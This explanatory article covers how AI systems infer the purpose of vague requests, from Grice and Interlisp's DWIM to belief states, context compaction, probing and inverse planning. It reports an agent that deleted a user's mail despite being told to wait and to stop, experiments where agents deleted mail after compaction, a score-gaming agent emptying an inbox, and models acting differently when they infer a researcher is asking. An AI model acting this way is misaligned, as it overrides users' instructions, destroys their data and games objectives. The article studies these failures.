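# How AI systems infer what a request is for and check their reading before they act

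## What a request says and what it is for

People usually direct AI systems in ordinary language and very few words. Someone types "Make this shorter" or "Clean up my inbox" and expects a result that fits a purpose they never stated. The system has to interpret the request and may misread it. Philosophers of language have studied for decades how human listeners infer what a speaker means. Computer scientists have tried to build machines that can do the same, and the problem is now part of AI alignment, a field which aims to build AI systems that pursue what people want from them.

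Mistakes do more harm when the system is an agent, meaning an AI system that takes actions with tools, such as editing files or sending mail. A user who gets a useless reply from a chatbot can rephrase the question, but an agent that misreads a request may have deleted files before anyone looks. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025, since revised), a public description of how the company wants its models to behave, lists among its risks an assistant that deletes all the files when a user says "clean up my desktop."

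### Words, intent, goal and plan

Suppose a person with a crowded mailbox writes to an email agent: "Clean up my inbox." She could mean at least three things.

- **A: make it readable.** The agent should archive old mail, so that what is left is worth looking at.
- **B: free storage.** The agent should delete bulky mail for good.
- **C: stop promotions.** The agent should unsubscribe her from the senders of advertising.

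The literal content of her request is what any English speaker could understand from the words, knowing who wrote them and when. In this case, she is asking for a certain mailbox to be put in better order. Her intent is what she wants to bring about, whether or not her words express it. The agent then adopts a goal, which is the state of affairs it tries to achieve, and follows a plan, which is a sequence of actions meant to achieve that goal. A, B and C are candidate goals. Each fits the literal content of her request and is one possible reading of her intent.

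It helps to keep these apart because an agent can misread what she wants or plan badly for it. If she wants storage and the agent adopts A, she will gain nothing even if it carries out its plan perfectly, since archived mail usually takes up as much room as before. If the agent rightly adopts B but deletes thousands of tiny messages and leaves the large attachments alone, it has understood her but planned badly. OpenAI's *Model Spec* similarly treats misunderstanding a task and making errors in carrying it out as separate risks.

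### Underspecified, ambiguous and mistaken requests

An underspecified request leaves out information needed to choose the right action. "Book me a flight to Boston on Friday" is easy to understand, but it doesn't specify a time or price limit. In the extreme case, the instruction is missing altogether, as in OpenAI's example of a user who pastes in only an error message, hoping for an explanation.

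An ambiguous request has two or more plausible readings that call for different actions. "Delete the photos I copied to the drive" could equally mean the copies on the drive or the originals on the laptop, which the user no longer needs now that copies exist. A wrong guess deletes the set the user meant to keep.

Other requests contain a mistake. For example, the organiser of a school trip might write "Send a payment reminder to everyone who has paid" when they mean "has not paid". The sentence is complete and has only one meaning, so a system that checks only for missing information and ambiguity will find no problem. The only clue is that people normally send payment reminders to those who still owe money, so the system has to consider whether the wording itself is wrong.

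The kinds overlap in practice. "Clean up my inbox" is ambiguous between A, B and C, and each of these is also underspecified. For example, A does not specify how old a message must be to count as old.

### Why people leave so much out

People talk to each other in the same way, so it would be odd to blame users for this. The standard account of why it works comes from the British philosopher Paul Grice, whose *Logic and Conversation* (1975) separates what a speaker says from what the speaker implies. In one of his examples, A asks how a friend is getting on in his new job at a bank, and B replies that he likes his colleagues and hasn't been to prison yet. A has to work out what B is implying by the remark about prison, perhaps that the friend is the sort to give in to temptation.

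On Grice's account, A can work it out because both parties assume that the other is cooperating. Under what he called the Cooperative Principle, speakers make the contribution that the accepted purpose of the exchange requires at that stage. Of the more specific maxims he placed under this principle, the ones about quantity matter most for short requests. Speakers should give as much information as the purpose requires, and no more. In Grice's comparison, someone who needs four screws while mending a car expects a helper to hand over four, not two or six.

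A speaker who trusts the listener to know the purpose of a request leaves out whatever the listener can supply. Grice's rule was to give as much information as is needed and no more. He was less sure about the "no more" half, since excess information might only waste time, but he noted that it can also mislead because hearers look for a point in it. For example, "Clean up my inbox, and don't email my boss" would lead most assistants to look for a reason for the second instruction, such as a recent problem with the boss.

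Grice framed his maxims as if people talked only to exchange information, but he said the scheme needed widening to cover directing what others do. His theory of meaning already covered that case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice* (2005) explains the theory with a driver who flashes her headlights at an oncoming car at night. She intends the other driver to believe that his lights are off, and to believe it partly because he recognises that she intends him to. Similarly, someone making a request wants the hearer to form an intention to act, partly because the hearer sees that the speaker wants the thing done. Someone who answers "Could you close the door?" with "Yes" and stays seated has understood the sentence but not that the speaker wants the door closed.

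A speaker can imply something and then take it back without contradiction. If B tells a driver who is low on gas that there is a station around the corner, B implies that it is open. B can still add, "but I don't know whether it is open." An assistant that acts on the unstated part of a request is therefore relying on something the user never committed to and could take back in a few more words.

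Some critics dispute Grice's account of how listeners get from words to intent. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some find his maxims too loosely worked out to explain many of the things people imply, and others derive the maxims from a more general principle of relevance. Another difficulty is that people mostly understand each other at once, with no sense of having reasoned about anyone's intentions. For a machine, the bigger problem may be Grice's condition that the parties share a goal and both know it. A newly installed agent may not know what "clean up" means in a particular office, as a colleague of ten years would.

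### Interlisp's "Do What I Mean"

DWIM, short for "Do What I Mean", was the first well-known software to guess at intent, which it did on a very small scale by correcting programmers' slips. It was a feature of Interlisp, a system for writing programs in Lisp, a language popular with early AI researchers. Warren Teitelman invented DWIM, and his *Interlisp Reference Manual* (1974) gives 1968 as the year he introduced it, though he later recalled the year as 1970.

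In *History of Interlisp*, a 2008 memoir, Teitelman recalls his annoyance when a Fortran compiler reported in 1960 that the word DIMENSION was misspelled on line 70 of his program. He wondered why, if the compiler could detect the misspelling, it didn't accept the word and go on. Years later, working at a teletype whose sticking keys doubled his letters, he realised that any competent Lisp programmer looking over his shoulder would see what he meant, even without knowing what the program was for.

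DWIM ran when Lisp encountered an undefined name, which would normally stop the program. It compared the name with a list of names suited to the context, measuring the number of differing letters as a proportion of the longer word's length. Doubled letters and simple transpositions did not count against a match. If one name was closest, and close enough, DWIM substituted it and the program continued. If two names tied, as CONS and COND do for CONZ, it made no correction. It also treated a stray 8 or 9 as a probable parenthesis typed without the shift key. In the manual's demonstration, a user defines a factorial function with several typing errors and runs it on the number 3. DWIM makes five repairs, two of them after asking the user, and the program prints the correct answer, 6.

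Users could choose how much freedom to give DWIM. Steele and Gabriel, in *Evolution of Lisp*, describe three possible responses to a suspected misspelling: correct it automatically, ask whether the correction is acceptable, or report an error. Even when DWIM was set to ask, it usually went ahead with the correction if the user did not reply within a set time. An agent with an unclear request still has roughly the same three options.

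Teitelman himself called DWIM the best known and "in some cases, reviled" feature of the system. One complaint was that it suited his own typing and nobody else's. According to *DWIM*, an entry in the Jargon File, a collection of programmers' folklore, frustrated users said the letters stood for "Damn Warren's Infernal Machine". Another complaint was that it rewrote things that were not typing errors. *Medley Forgiveness*, a chapter in a beginner's guide to a later version of Interlisp, warns that DWIM may misread an unfamiliar hyphenated name such as MY-FUNCTION as a subtraction. A third objection was to the whole idea. Daly (2023), in *DWIM reference in Lisp In Small Pieces*, quotes a textbook passage arguing that accepting more and more irregular input is dangerous because it hides errors that would otherwise be easy to detect.

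According to the Jargon File, Teitelman added DWIM to the command interpreter at Xerox PARC, the research centre where he then worked. A colleague typed "delete *$" to remove his backup files, whose names ended in a dollar sign. There were no such files, so DWIM interpreted the command as "delete *", reported this, and began deleting every file on the disk. He stopped it after about half a dozen files.

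The story may have been exaggerated in retelling, but it exposes the weak point in the Interlisp manual's case for DWIM. The manual's chapter on the feature, *Automatic Error Correction*, says "no harm is done" when DWIM guesses wrong, because the error would have forced the user to step in anyway, and the user can undo the change. A footnote makes an exception for corrections that start a destructive computation, and adds that none had happened yet. In the deletion story, the colleague meant exactly what he typed, and his command would have done nothing if taken literally, so the guess caused all the damage.

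DWIM also guessed at much less than its name suggests. It worked out which word the programmer had meant to type, and the manual states that such errors can be fixed without any information about the purpose of the program. An agent choosing between A, B and C does need information about purpose.

### Gaming an objective and misreading an instruction

Two different failures can lead an email agent to delete every message in a user's inbox. One is specification gaming, in which a system does well by the objective its designers wrote down, but in a way they did not want. Suppose developers train the agent with a score that rises as the number of messages in the inbox falls, and the agent learns to delete everything. It has not misunderstood anyone, because its training never rewarded it for finding out what users wanted.

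A second agent might aim at what the user wants but take "clean up" to mean "empty". It would delete everything too. One way to tell the agents apart would be to inform both that the user wanted to keep her mail. The second would change its plan, while the first would carry on unless the news affected its score. Better information corrects a misreading, but a badly written objective has to be rewritten, and the system usually needs more training afterward. The two problems are harder to tell apart in real systems, because training also shapes how a system reads instructions.

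People often fail to distinguish misalignment from misunderstanding the task. OpenAI's *Model Spec* puts both under the heading "misaligned goals", along with being misled by a third party. One of the remedies it offers is asking clarifying questions, which should help an agent that has misread its user but would do little for one that is optimizing for the wrong score.

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano defines alignment by an AI's motives, not its knowledge or ability. In *Clarifying "AI Alignment"* (2018), he calls an AI aligned with a person, H, when it "is trying to do what H wants it to do". He used the more specific name "intent alignment" in a 2021 interview with the podcast AXRP. In his example, an assistant goes out to buy apples because it believes H likes them, but H prefers oranges. Christiano counts the assistant as aligned because it was trying to do what H wants. Teaching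 it more about H would make it a better assistant without making it more aligned.

He adds that an aligned assistant would also try to do what H wants when deciding whether to ask about the fruit. It would weigh how much the choice matters to H, how sure it already is, and how annoying the question would be. It can also misjudge this and not ask when it should have.

Christiano concedes that the definition is "extremely imprecise". It is unclear what "trying" means for a machine, and he finds "what H wants" even more problematic. He also grants that a broader definition that counts the apples as a failure would be defensible. He prefers the narrow one because the errors it leaves out seem to him less urgent and likely to need quite different techniques. Those errors are still urgent for the woman with the inbox, because an agent can be aligned in Christiano's sense and delete her mail.

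### Degrees of belief

An agent that might be wrong about someone's intent needs a way to represent its doubt. The usual tool is probability, understood as a degree of belief. Giving a candidate goal a probability of one half means being as ready to bet on it as against it. When the agent gets new evidence, it can revise these beliefs with Bayes' rule. It multiplies each goal's earlier probability by the probability of the evidence if that goal were the true one, then rescales the results so that they add up to one. A goal therefore becomes more probable when it makes the evidence less surprising than the other goals do.

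An agent's goal distribution is the set of probabilities it gives to A, B and C, based on what it has seen so far. The words "Clean up my inbox" do little to separate the three, since a person with any of these aims might well have typed them. If she had received a warning an hour before she wrote that her mailbox was almost full, the distribution would shift towards B.

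## How a system represents the purpose of a request

An agent working through an inbox has to store its interpretation of the request somewhere. Its designers may give it an explicit format, such as a template with blanks, a tree of goals, a set of tests or a written note. Otherwise, whatever it has inferred about the user exists only as numbers inside a language model.

### Slots and belief states

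Traditional dialogue systems, such as automated booking lines, turn a request into an intent label and a set of slots. The label names one of the tasks the system can do, so it covers much less than a person's intent. "Book me a flight to Boston on Friday" becomes the label "book flight", with Boston in the destination slot and Friday in the date slot. The slot for the time stays empty, so the system asks for it. The designer of an email agent might provide this frame:

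- **Label:** tidy mailbox
- **Action:** archive, delete or unsubscribe
- **Target:** old mail, large mail or promotions
- **Minimum age:** a number of days

"Clean up my inbox" fills in the label but leaves the other three slots empty, so the missing information is easy to see. But the frame has no slot for why the woman wants this done. If a colleague is taking over her mailbox on Monday, for example, that affects which messages should stay.

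An ordinary frame also holds only one value per slot, even when several are plausible. A belief state instead gives every possible value a probability, which the system updates as the conversation continues. If the user adds "I never read any of this", promotions become a more likely target, but old mail remains possible.

Echarghaoui, Wu and Fox point out in *BALAR* (2026) that classical systems of this kind track uncertainty only within a structure that the designers fixed in advance. In their own system, a language model builds the structure for each request. It proposes several dimensions on which the request is unclear, lists possible values for each, and labels every value likely, neutral or unlikely. Ordinary code turns the labels into probabilities and updates them by Bayes' rule after each answer from the user. If the prepared questions can't narrow the possibilities enough in the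 remaining rounds, the system adds new dimensions. This structure could include the handover on Monday, provided the model proposes the reason for the clean-up as a dimension.

BALAR starts by assuming, for simplicity, that the dimensions are independent. Suppose half the people who write "Clean up my inbox" want large mail deleted and the other half want old mail archived. Each action and each target then has a probability of 1/2, so each of the four combinations gets 1/4. Half the starting probability therefore falls on deleting old mail or archiving large mail, neither of which anyone in this example wants. The user's answers can correct this, but the system has to ask extra questions. Echarghaoui and colleagues tested BALAR on detective cases, puzzles and medical diagnosis, where it beat every method they compared it with. However, those tasks have a correct answer, while someone with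 a messy inbox may not have decided what she wants.

### Goal trees

A frame records what the user asked for, but usually not why. In a goal tree, each goal sits above the means of achieving it, so a system can move up the tree to find the reason for a goal and down to find how to achieve it.

Suppose the woman has seen the warning that her mailbox is almost full and writes "Archive everything older than a year." An agent that records only the instruction will carry it out and report success. An agent that also records "free storage" as the goal above it can predict, before it starts, that archiving will probably free no space. The instruction alone would not reveal the problem, because people often have good reasons to archive old mail.

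It is hard to know where such a tree should stop. Above "free storage" there is presumably another goal, such as continuing to receive mail, and buying more space would serve that too. Each higher goal is another guess at something the user didn't say, and the goals soon become so general that almost anything could serve them. A tree also has no obvious place for "leave my boss's messages alone", which restricts every branch and isn't itself a means of cleaning up.

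People sometimes write these trees by hand. PaperBench, a benchmark in which agents try to replicate machine-learning papers, has a weighted tree of required outcomes for each paper. A language model marks each of the smallest outcomes as a pass or fail, and the marks are combined into a score at the top. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) used a cheaper version that grades only the branches about writing code and doesn't run it. That is a reasonable way to cut costs, but an agent could score well with code that doesn't meet the goal at the top of the tree, which is to reproduce the paper's results.

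### Tests and conditions

A system can also represent a goal as a specification, which is a list of conditions on the result that a program can check. For reading A, making the inbox readable, the conditions might be that the inbox contains nothing older than 30 days and that every message still exists somewhere in the mailbox, which rules out deletion. For reading B, the condition might be that the mailbox takes up at least five gigabytes less than before. An agent can run these checks at any time to determine exactly when it has finished. But it would also pass the check for B by deleting the user's family photos, because nobody wrote a condition about photos.

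Some wishes concern how the work is done rather than the result. In ProgramBench, another benchmark that Salle and colleagues used, an agent gets a program that it can run but not read, and has to write new source code that behaves the same way. Tests compare the new program's behaviour with the original's. The prompt forbids the agent to copy the original, use the internet, or build a wrapper around the original program. A wrapper would behave just like the original, so these tests would not catch it. The researchers therefore had a language model read the record of each run to look for violations. An instruction to an email agent such as "ask me before you delete anything" raises the same difficulty. Two agents could leave identical mailboxes although only one asked, so the check has to examine the log of actions as well as the mailbox.

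### Written notes and what happens when they are shortened

Most current agents record the purpose of a task in ordinary language. The request, later instructions and the agent's own notes are stored in the model's context window (the text it can take into account at one time) or in a memory file that software loads into that window. Text can express reasons, exceptions and rules about method, and it can state a fact such as "a colleague takes over on Monday" in one sentence.

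A sentence stating what the user wants may be lost during a long task. When the task nearly fills the context window, the software usually has a model summarise the work so far and then discards the original text, a process developers call compaction. In February 2026 Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, asked OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent, to suggest what it would archive or delete in her inbox, adding "don't action until I tell you to". The agent started deleting mail and continued despite several messages telling it to stop. In a post quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2026), Yue said the method had worked on a small test inbox, but her real one was big enough to trigger compaction, which lost the instruction. The lost instruction may not fully explain the deletions. According to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her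 emails*, Yue had earlier removed all the "be proactive" instructions she could find in the agent's files, and wondered whether she had missed one.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, recreated the incident in an experiment. They gave an agent built on the model gpt-oss-120b a similar inbox task and instruction to wait. At 100,000 tokens (words or parts of words), they compacted its context into a summary, then sent a scripted message that told it to continue but did not authorise any deletion. In 100 sessions, the agent never deleted anything before compaction. Afterwards it deleted mail in 30 of them, and in 28 of those the instruction was missing from the summary. When the researchers repeated the instruction just after compaction, the agent still deleted mail in 13 sessions, so keeping the instruction in context helps but doesn't guarantee that the agent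 will follow it.

They also inserted many kinds of standing instructions into long conversations and found that the summaries kept only 17% of them on average. Salle and colleagues found much smaller losses in 44 real coding sessions, where the next summary kept 81% of the 269 constraints users had given. The results probably differ because the first study used mostly open-weight models to write the summaries and placed instructions artificially in conversations about other things.

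In the real sessions, summaries dropped 6.2% of the features that users had asked for, but 35.9% of instructions about how to work and 36.8% of instructions about what to leave alone. Salle and colleagues suspect that a model summarising its work keeps what it needs to continue, and it can continue without those instructions. An agent can also recover a lost feature request by looking at its own half-finished files. Similarly, an email agent could infer from a half-sorted mailbox that it had been sorting, but not that the user wanted to approve each deletion.

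Repeated compaction makes this worse, because each summary builds on the last. In ProgramBench, the first summary was missing about one of the three rules on average and the tenth was missing about two, even though the summarising prompt asked for constraints. GPT-5.3-Codex, the oldest model tested, lost 2.73 of the three rules per summary, while Claude Opus 4.6 lost 0.51, so better models may reduce the problem.

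Wang and colleagues reduced the loss by keeping standing instructions in a separate list. A small language model read only the user's messages and copied out these instructions, and the software attached the list to each summary. The list kept between 90% and 95% of the instructions. In a test with two possible answers, where chance is 50%, compliance rose from about 54% to between 93% and 96%.

### What a language model holds without an explicit goal

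Many assistants have only a language model and a conversation, with no frame, tree or tests. As the model processes text, each of its layers produces long lists of numbers called activations. To find out what information these carry, researchers train a probe, a simple classifier that predicts some fact from the activations alone. They may then try steering the model, changing its activations in a chosen direction while it writes, to see whether its behaviour changes.

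In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (2024), an early study of this kind, Yida Chen and colleagues trained probes to predict users' age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from a Llama 2 chat model's activations during synthetic conversations. The probes were very accurate, scoring between 0.94 and 0.98, but Garg (2026) showed in *How High Is 0.6?* that this proves little, because a classifier given only the text of the conversations scored between 0.92 and 0.98. The role-played users were written to reveal these attributes, so the probes may have detected nothing beyond the wording.

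Kwon (2026), in *They Infer What You Meant*, designed a study of intent that largely avoids this problem. In each message, someone shares a thing they made, such as a birdhouse, and wants either recognition or criticism. Both versions end with the same words and differ only in an earlier clause. On wordings absent from the training data, a classifier that counted words did no better than chance (0.48), while the probe scored 1.00 in all six models. In a harder version, the sender never states a preference but mentions, for example, that the object is a birthday present for their mother or is going into a portfolio. The probe then scored between 0.87 and 0.95, and the word-count classifier scored 0.65.

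A similar experiment could test for readings A and B. In half the messages, the user would mention a storage warning, and in the other half, the user would complain about never finding anything. Every message would end with "Clean up my inbox."

The models did not always act on the information. Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, offered unwanted feedback to about a third of the people who wanted recognition. Steering raised the share of suitable replies from 65% to 98%, and a plain instruction in the prompt raised it to 93%. Two other models had a similar gap, which steering narrowed, and the remaining three already did well. But when Kwon applied steering to people who had asked for blunt criticism, the share of replies containing feedback fell from 77% to 7% in one Qwen model and from 80% to 12% in the other. Kwon argues from the geometry of the activations that the direction represents intent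 and is not just a switch for feedback. Even so, steering imposed the same intent on everyone and did not make the models better at following each person's own intent.

Other probes test for ambiguity itself. Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Neurons Carry Strong Signals of Question Ambiguity in LLMs*, separated ambiguous from clear questions with 91% to 97% accuracy in three models with seven or eight billion parameters. When they steered the models on ambiguous questions that each had originally answered directly, between 54% and 93% of the replies changed to a request for clarification or a refusal. The clear questions were mostly the ambiguous ones with details added, for example "in Russia" after "Who was the president in 1989?" The probe may therefore have partly learned to detect extra detail, a kind of shortcut that Garg's comparison can expose.

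Steering can also create doubt where there should be none. In an example from *Improving Confidence Estimation in Language Models with Linear Representations of Ambiguity* (2026), a model called a question about the "current Dalai Lama" unambiguous before steering and slightly ambiguous afterward. *AmbiSteer* (2026) uses a probe to decide when to steer models that answer questions about images, because steering on every input can lead to needless questions.

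In *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied what models infer about their users in natural conversations. They asked each model multiple-choice questions about the user's attributes, including education, mood and whether the user meant well. They then trained a system to compress the model's activations into 128 numbers. A second copy of the model could give the same answers from these numbers without seeing the conversation. Editing the numbers flipped 78% of the targeted answers in Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 13% for random edits, and editing the inferred intent also changed how often the model refused requests. The researchers also tested probes trained on artificial messages in which users announce their attributes. These probes scored 0.98 or 0.99 on similar messages, but only 0.39 to 0.43 on natural conversations.

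A successful probe doesn't show that the model uses the information the probe detects. *Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) found that models often recognise an ambiguous question when asked whether it is ambiguous, yet rarely ask for clarification. Steering is better evidence of use, but it doesn't confirm that the probe found what the model relies on. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) reports that in one model, steering along a direction changed behaviour even though that direction barely separated true statements from false ones.

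A probe may also find an agent's own plan, which could be a poor match for what its user wants. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) describes probes that predicted an agent's next move in a navigation task 66% of the time and its next five moves about 7% of the time.

Evidence about the strongest models is mostly behavioural, since outside researchers can't see their activations. In *user awareness in frontier models*, Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues report that such models, including Claude Sonnet 5, can behave differently when they infer that the user is a well-known AI researcher, for example by reporting less confidence about their own behaviour. This suggests that the models keep track of who is asking, but reveals little about how they represent what that person wants.

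### Explicit and implicit forms compared

A user who sees "Action: delete" in a frame can change it to "archive" without changing the other slots. Editing activations is much less precise. When Holmov and colleagues changed one belief about the user in Llama, 37% of the answers about the other twelve attributes changed. Probes also cover only the options researchers thought to include, so a probe for A, B and C would miss the handover to a colleague, as the frame does.

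The model has no such fixed list. It can take account of the handover as soon as the user mentions it. In a small follow-up test, Kwon's probe, trained only on templates, correctly classified all 23 hand-written messages, including one from someone six months sober who just wanted to tell somebody. Designers therefore have reason to combine the model's own interpretation with an explicit list, as Wang and colleagues did with their list of standing instructions. An email agent could leave most of the interpretation to the model but keep a short explicit record of the information that would do the most damage if lost, such as whether it has permission to delete.

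## Inferring the goal from words, actions and context

An agent that holds a goal distribution over readings A, B and C needs a way to work out the probability of each. One well-studied method is inverse planning, which infers a person's goal by finding the one that best explains what they did and said. This reverses ordinary planning, which starts from a goal and looks for actions that achieve it.

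Psychologists have used the idea to explain how people understand each other. *Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) describes a woman who is walking down a street when she suddenly turns and runs the other way. An onlooker might guess that she changed her mind about where to go, or that she had just posted a letter and was rushing to her next errand. Baker and colleagues built models that make such guesses about figures moving through simple mazes, then tested in three experiments how well the models predicted people's guesses. The results supported the view that people reason in roughly this way. But many goals can explain the same few steps, so the method works only if the observer already has a good idea of what people tend to want.

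### The calculation, step by step

The method applies Bayes' rule in four steps.

1. List the candidate goals.
2. Give each goal a prior, which is its probability before the system considers the new evidence.
3. For each goal, estimate how probable the person's actions and words would be if that goal were the true one. These estimates are called likelihoods.
4. Multiply each prior by its likelihoods, then divide every result by their total, a step known as normalising.

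With g for a goal, a for the person's actions and u for their words, the rule is:

P(g | u, a) ∝ P(g) × P(a | g) × P(u | g, a)

The vertical bar means "given", and ∝ means "is proportional to", which is used here because the probabilities have not yet been normalised. The last term includes the actions because people choose their words to suit what they have just done. For example, someone who has just put three plates on a table can ask "Could you get the forks?" without saying how many.

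Suppose that, of the people who ask an email agent to tidy their mail, 50% want a readable inbox, 30% want to free up storage and 20% want no more promotions. Someone who wants a readable inbox would write "Clean up my inbox" with probability 0.6, and someone with either of the other goals would write it with probability 0.3. Multiplying each group's share by its probability gives 0.30, 0.09 and 0.06, which add up to 0.45. Dividing each product by that total gives the probability that a person who wrote those words has each goal, which is 0.67 for a readable inbox, 0.20 for storage and 0.13 for promotions.

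The agent then notices that the woman opened her mailbox's storage page just before she wrote. People who want to free up storage often do this, and other people rarely do.

| | A: readable | B: storage | C: promotions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Likelihood of the words | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Probability after the words | 0.67 | 0.20 | 0.13 |
| Likelihood of opening the storage page | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
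| Probability after both | 0.28 | 0.67 | 0.06 |

After a single click, B is the most probable goal, although A was the most probable from the words alone. The chance that she doesn't want B is still one in three, and whether the agent should act on those odds depends on how serious a mistake would be.

The example simplifies by using the same likelihoods for her words whether or not she had visited the storage page. If she assumed the agent knew about the visit, she had less reason to mention storage, so her vague wording would count less against B.

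Some newer assistants look for clues of this kind on the user's screen. *Deep Personalization* (2026) describes a desktop assistant that works from recent screenshots. It prompts a model to describe what is happening, including any signs that the user is stuck, and to infer the user's immediate intent. The output format allows several intents but has no place for their probabilities. *Act2Intention* (2026) does something similar on phones, using one prompt to get a description of each tap and its purpose, and another to infer the intentions behind a series of taps.

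### Scoring what people do

The likelihoods in the table are invented, but a system can calculate them if it has a model of how people choose actions. The usual choice is a noisily rational model, in which people tend to take the cheapest route to their goal but sometimes don't:

P(a | g) = exp(−β Q(a, g)) / Σ exp(−β Q(a′, g))

Q(a, g) is the estimated cost of reaching goal g by a route that begins with action a. The sum in the denominator covers every action a′ the person could have taken. β sets how reliably they choose well. At β = 0 they pick at random, and when β is large they almost always take the lowest-cost route.

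Suppose the woman can either open the storage page or stay in her message list, and we compare the two options by the number of clicks they take. Starting from the storage page saves her two clicks if she wants B and adds three if she wants A or C. With β = 0.7, the formula gives a probability of 0.80 that she opens the page if she wants B and 0.11 if she wants A or C. These are close to the numbers in the table.

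### Scoring what people say

Grice's maxims of quantity suggest that a listener can learn something from what a cooperative speaker chose not to say. The Rational Speech Acts framework, which Goodman and Frank review in *Pragmatic Language Interpretation as Probabilistic Inference*, calculates this inference by modeling an imaginary literal listener, a speaker who plans for that listener, and a pragmatic listener who reasons about the speaker.

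In a simplified version of an example from *An Incremental Iterated Response Model of Pragmatics* (2018), a speaker wants to point out one of two red things, a dress and something else, and can say only "red dress" or "red object".

- **The literal listener** goes by the meaning of the words alone. "Red object" fits both things, so each gets a probability of 1/2. "Red dress" fits only the dress.
- **The speaker** favours phrases that would lead the literal listener to the right thing. For the dress, "red dress" scores 1 and "red object" scores 1/2, so the speaker says "red object" one time in three. For the other thing, "red object" is the only true phrase, so the speaker always uses it.
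- **The pragmatic listener** hears "red object" and compares 1/3 with 1. If the two things were equally likely to begin with, the dress now has a probability of 1/4 and the other thing 3/4.

*Pragmatics in Language Grounding* (2022) explains that the listener asks why the speaker used this phrase and not another. This reasoning favours A as the reading of "Clean up my inbox". Someone who wanted storage could have written "Free up some space", and someone tired of advertising could have written "Unsubscribe me from these", but someone who wanted a readable inbox had no obviously clearer phrase to use. A literal listener would leave the priors unchanged, because the words fit all three goals equally well.

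The framework can also account for the effort of producing longer or more difficult phrases. A user typing on a phone may choose a vague request even when a clearer one exists, so the agent should read less into her choice of words. According to Goodman and Frank, the framework can be extended to hyperbole and irony if the listener also reasons about the speaker's aims. An agent would need to do this if a user complained of "ten million emails".

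In its basic form, the framework needs a list of everything the speaker could have said. Listing two phrases about a dress is easy, but nobody can list every way of asking for help with a mailbox.

### The 2023 study and CLIPS

A language model can get around this problem because it assigns a probability to any string of words. Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2023) used GPT-3 for this purpose in *Inferring the Goals of Communicating Agents from Actions and Instructions*. In their grid-based puzzle, a human and a robot work together so that the human can collect one of four coloured gems. Some gems are behind locked doors, and each door needs a key of the same colour. The human gives the robot one instruction at the start, such as "Can you unlock the blue door for me?" The system observes without taking part and infers which gem the team is after.

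For each gem, a planner works out the best joint plan. A program then picks out the steps the human would need to mention, such as the robot unlocking a door, and writes them in a formal notation. GPT-3 receives these steps, along with seven examples of how people put such steps into words. The system uses GPT-3 only to calculate the probability of the human's actual instruction given these steps. If the instruction is to unlock the blue door, that probability should be high for plans that include this step and low for plans that don't. The system multiplies the probability by the prior, then updates the result with the noisily rational formula each time the human or robot moves.

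In one puzzle, the human could reach the green gem without help, and the red gem was nearer the red door. The request to unlock the blue door therefore suggested that the human wanted the yellow or blue gem, and both the system and the human judges then judged those gems more likely to be the goal.

Ying and colleagues compared the system with 120 people, half of whom saw the instructions. Across 20 scenarios, the system's probabilities correlated with people's average judgments at 0.97 with the instructions and 0.93 without them. The instruction mattered most at the start, when it raised the probability of the true goal from 0.25 to 0.64. By the end, the team's actions had revealed the goal, and the system was almost certain of it with or without the instruction.

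*Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues, 2024) describes CLIPS, a system that helps a person as well as observing them. CLIPS models the person as someone who plans for both of them but mentions only a few important steps of the plan. Several sets of steps could lead to the same instruction, so CLIPS adds up their probabilities. It then chooses the action with the lowest expected cost across all the goals it still considers possible.

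The 2023 observer treated both the human's and the robot's moves as evidence. A helper that did the same might infer from its own inactivity that the human didn't need its help, so CLIPS updates its beliefs from the human's actions but not from its own.

The researchers tested CLIPS on 30 gem puzzles and 25 tasks in a simulated home. They compared it with versions that used only the words or only the actions, and with literal assistants that interpreted the instruction without considering the human's actions or goal. They also gave the gem puzzles to 100 people and to GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that could read images. The table shows results on the gem puzzles. Precision is the share of the chosen actions that were right, and recall is the share of the right actions that were chosen.

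| | Probability given to the true goal | Precision | Recall | Correlation with people's goal judgments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.85 | – |
| CLIPS | 0.74 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.93 |
| Words only | 0.55 | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.74 |
| Actions only | 0.31 | 0.43 | 0.40 | 0.15 |
| Best literal assistant | – | 0.65 | 0.54 | – |
| GPT-4V | 0.29 | 0.39 | 0.37 | 0.10 |

In one puzzle, the human asked for a red key but needed two to reach the red gem. CLIPS fetched both, while the literal assistants did not. In another, the human asked for a red door to be unlocked when there were two. CLIPS chose the one that led to both gems the human might want, so it could help without knowing which gem was the goal. The results in the simulated home were similar. CLIPS gave the true goal a probability of 0.63, while the version that used only words gave it 0.37.

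The GPT-4V scores are now only of historical interest, because the model is several generations old and received a single still image of each puzzle, while the human judges watched an animation. The comparison with the literal assistants is of more lasting interest, because they also used language models to interpret the instruction but had no model of why the person was asking.

CLIPS had an easier job than an email agent would. The researchers had described each small world in a formal planning language, and the goal was always one of four gems or one of six to twelve household tasks. CLIPS checked every possible goal, which becomes impractical as the number grows, and it couldn't ask questions.

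### Asking a language model for the goal directly

An alternative is to show a language model the evidence and ask it for the probabilities. In *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models*, Gusmão, Oren and colleagues (2026) did this with four planning problems, including stacking blocks and delivering packages. Each model received the rules, the candidate goals and between 10% and 100% of someone's actions. It had to score every goal and return those with the highest score. Its answer was correct if it included the true goal.

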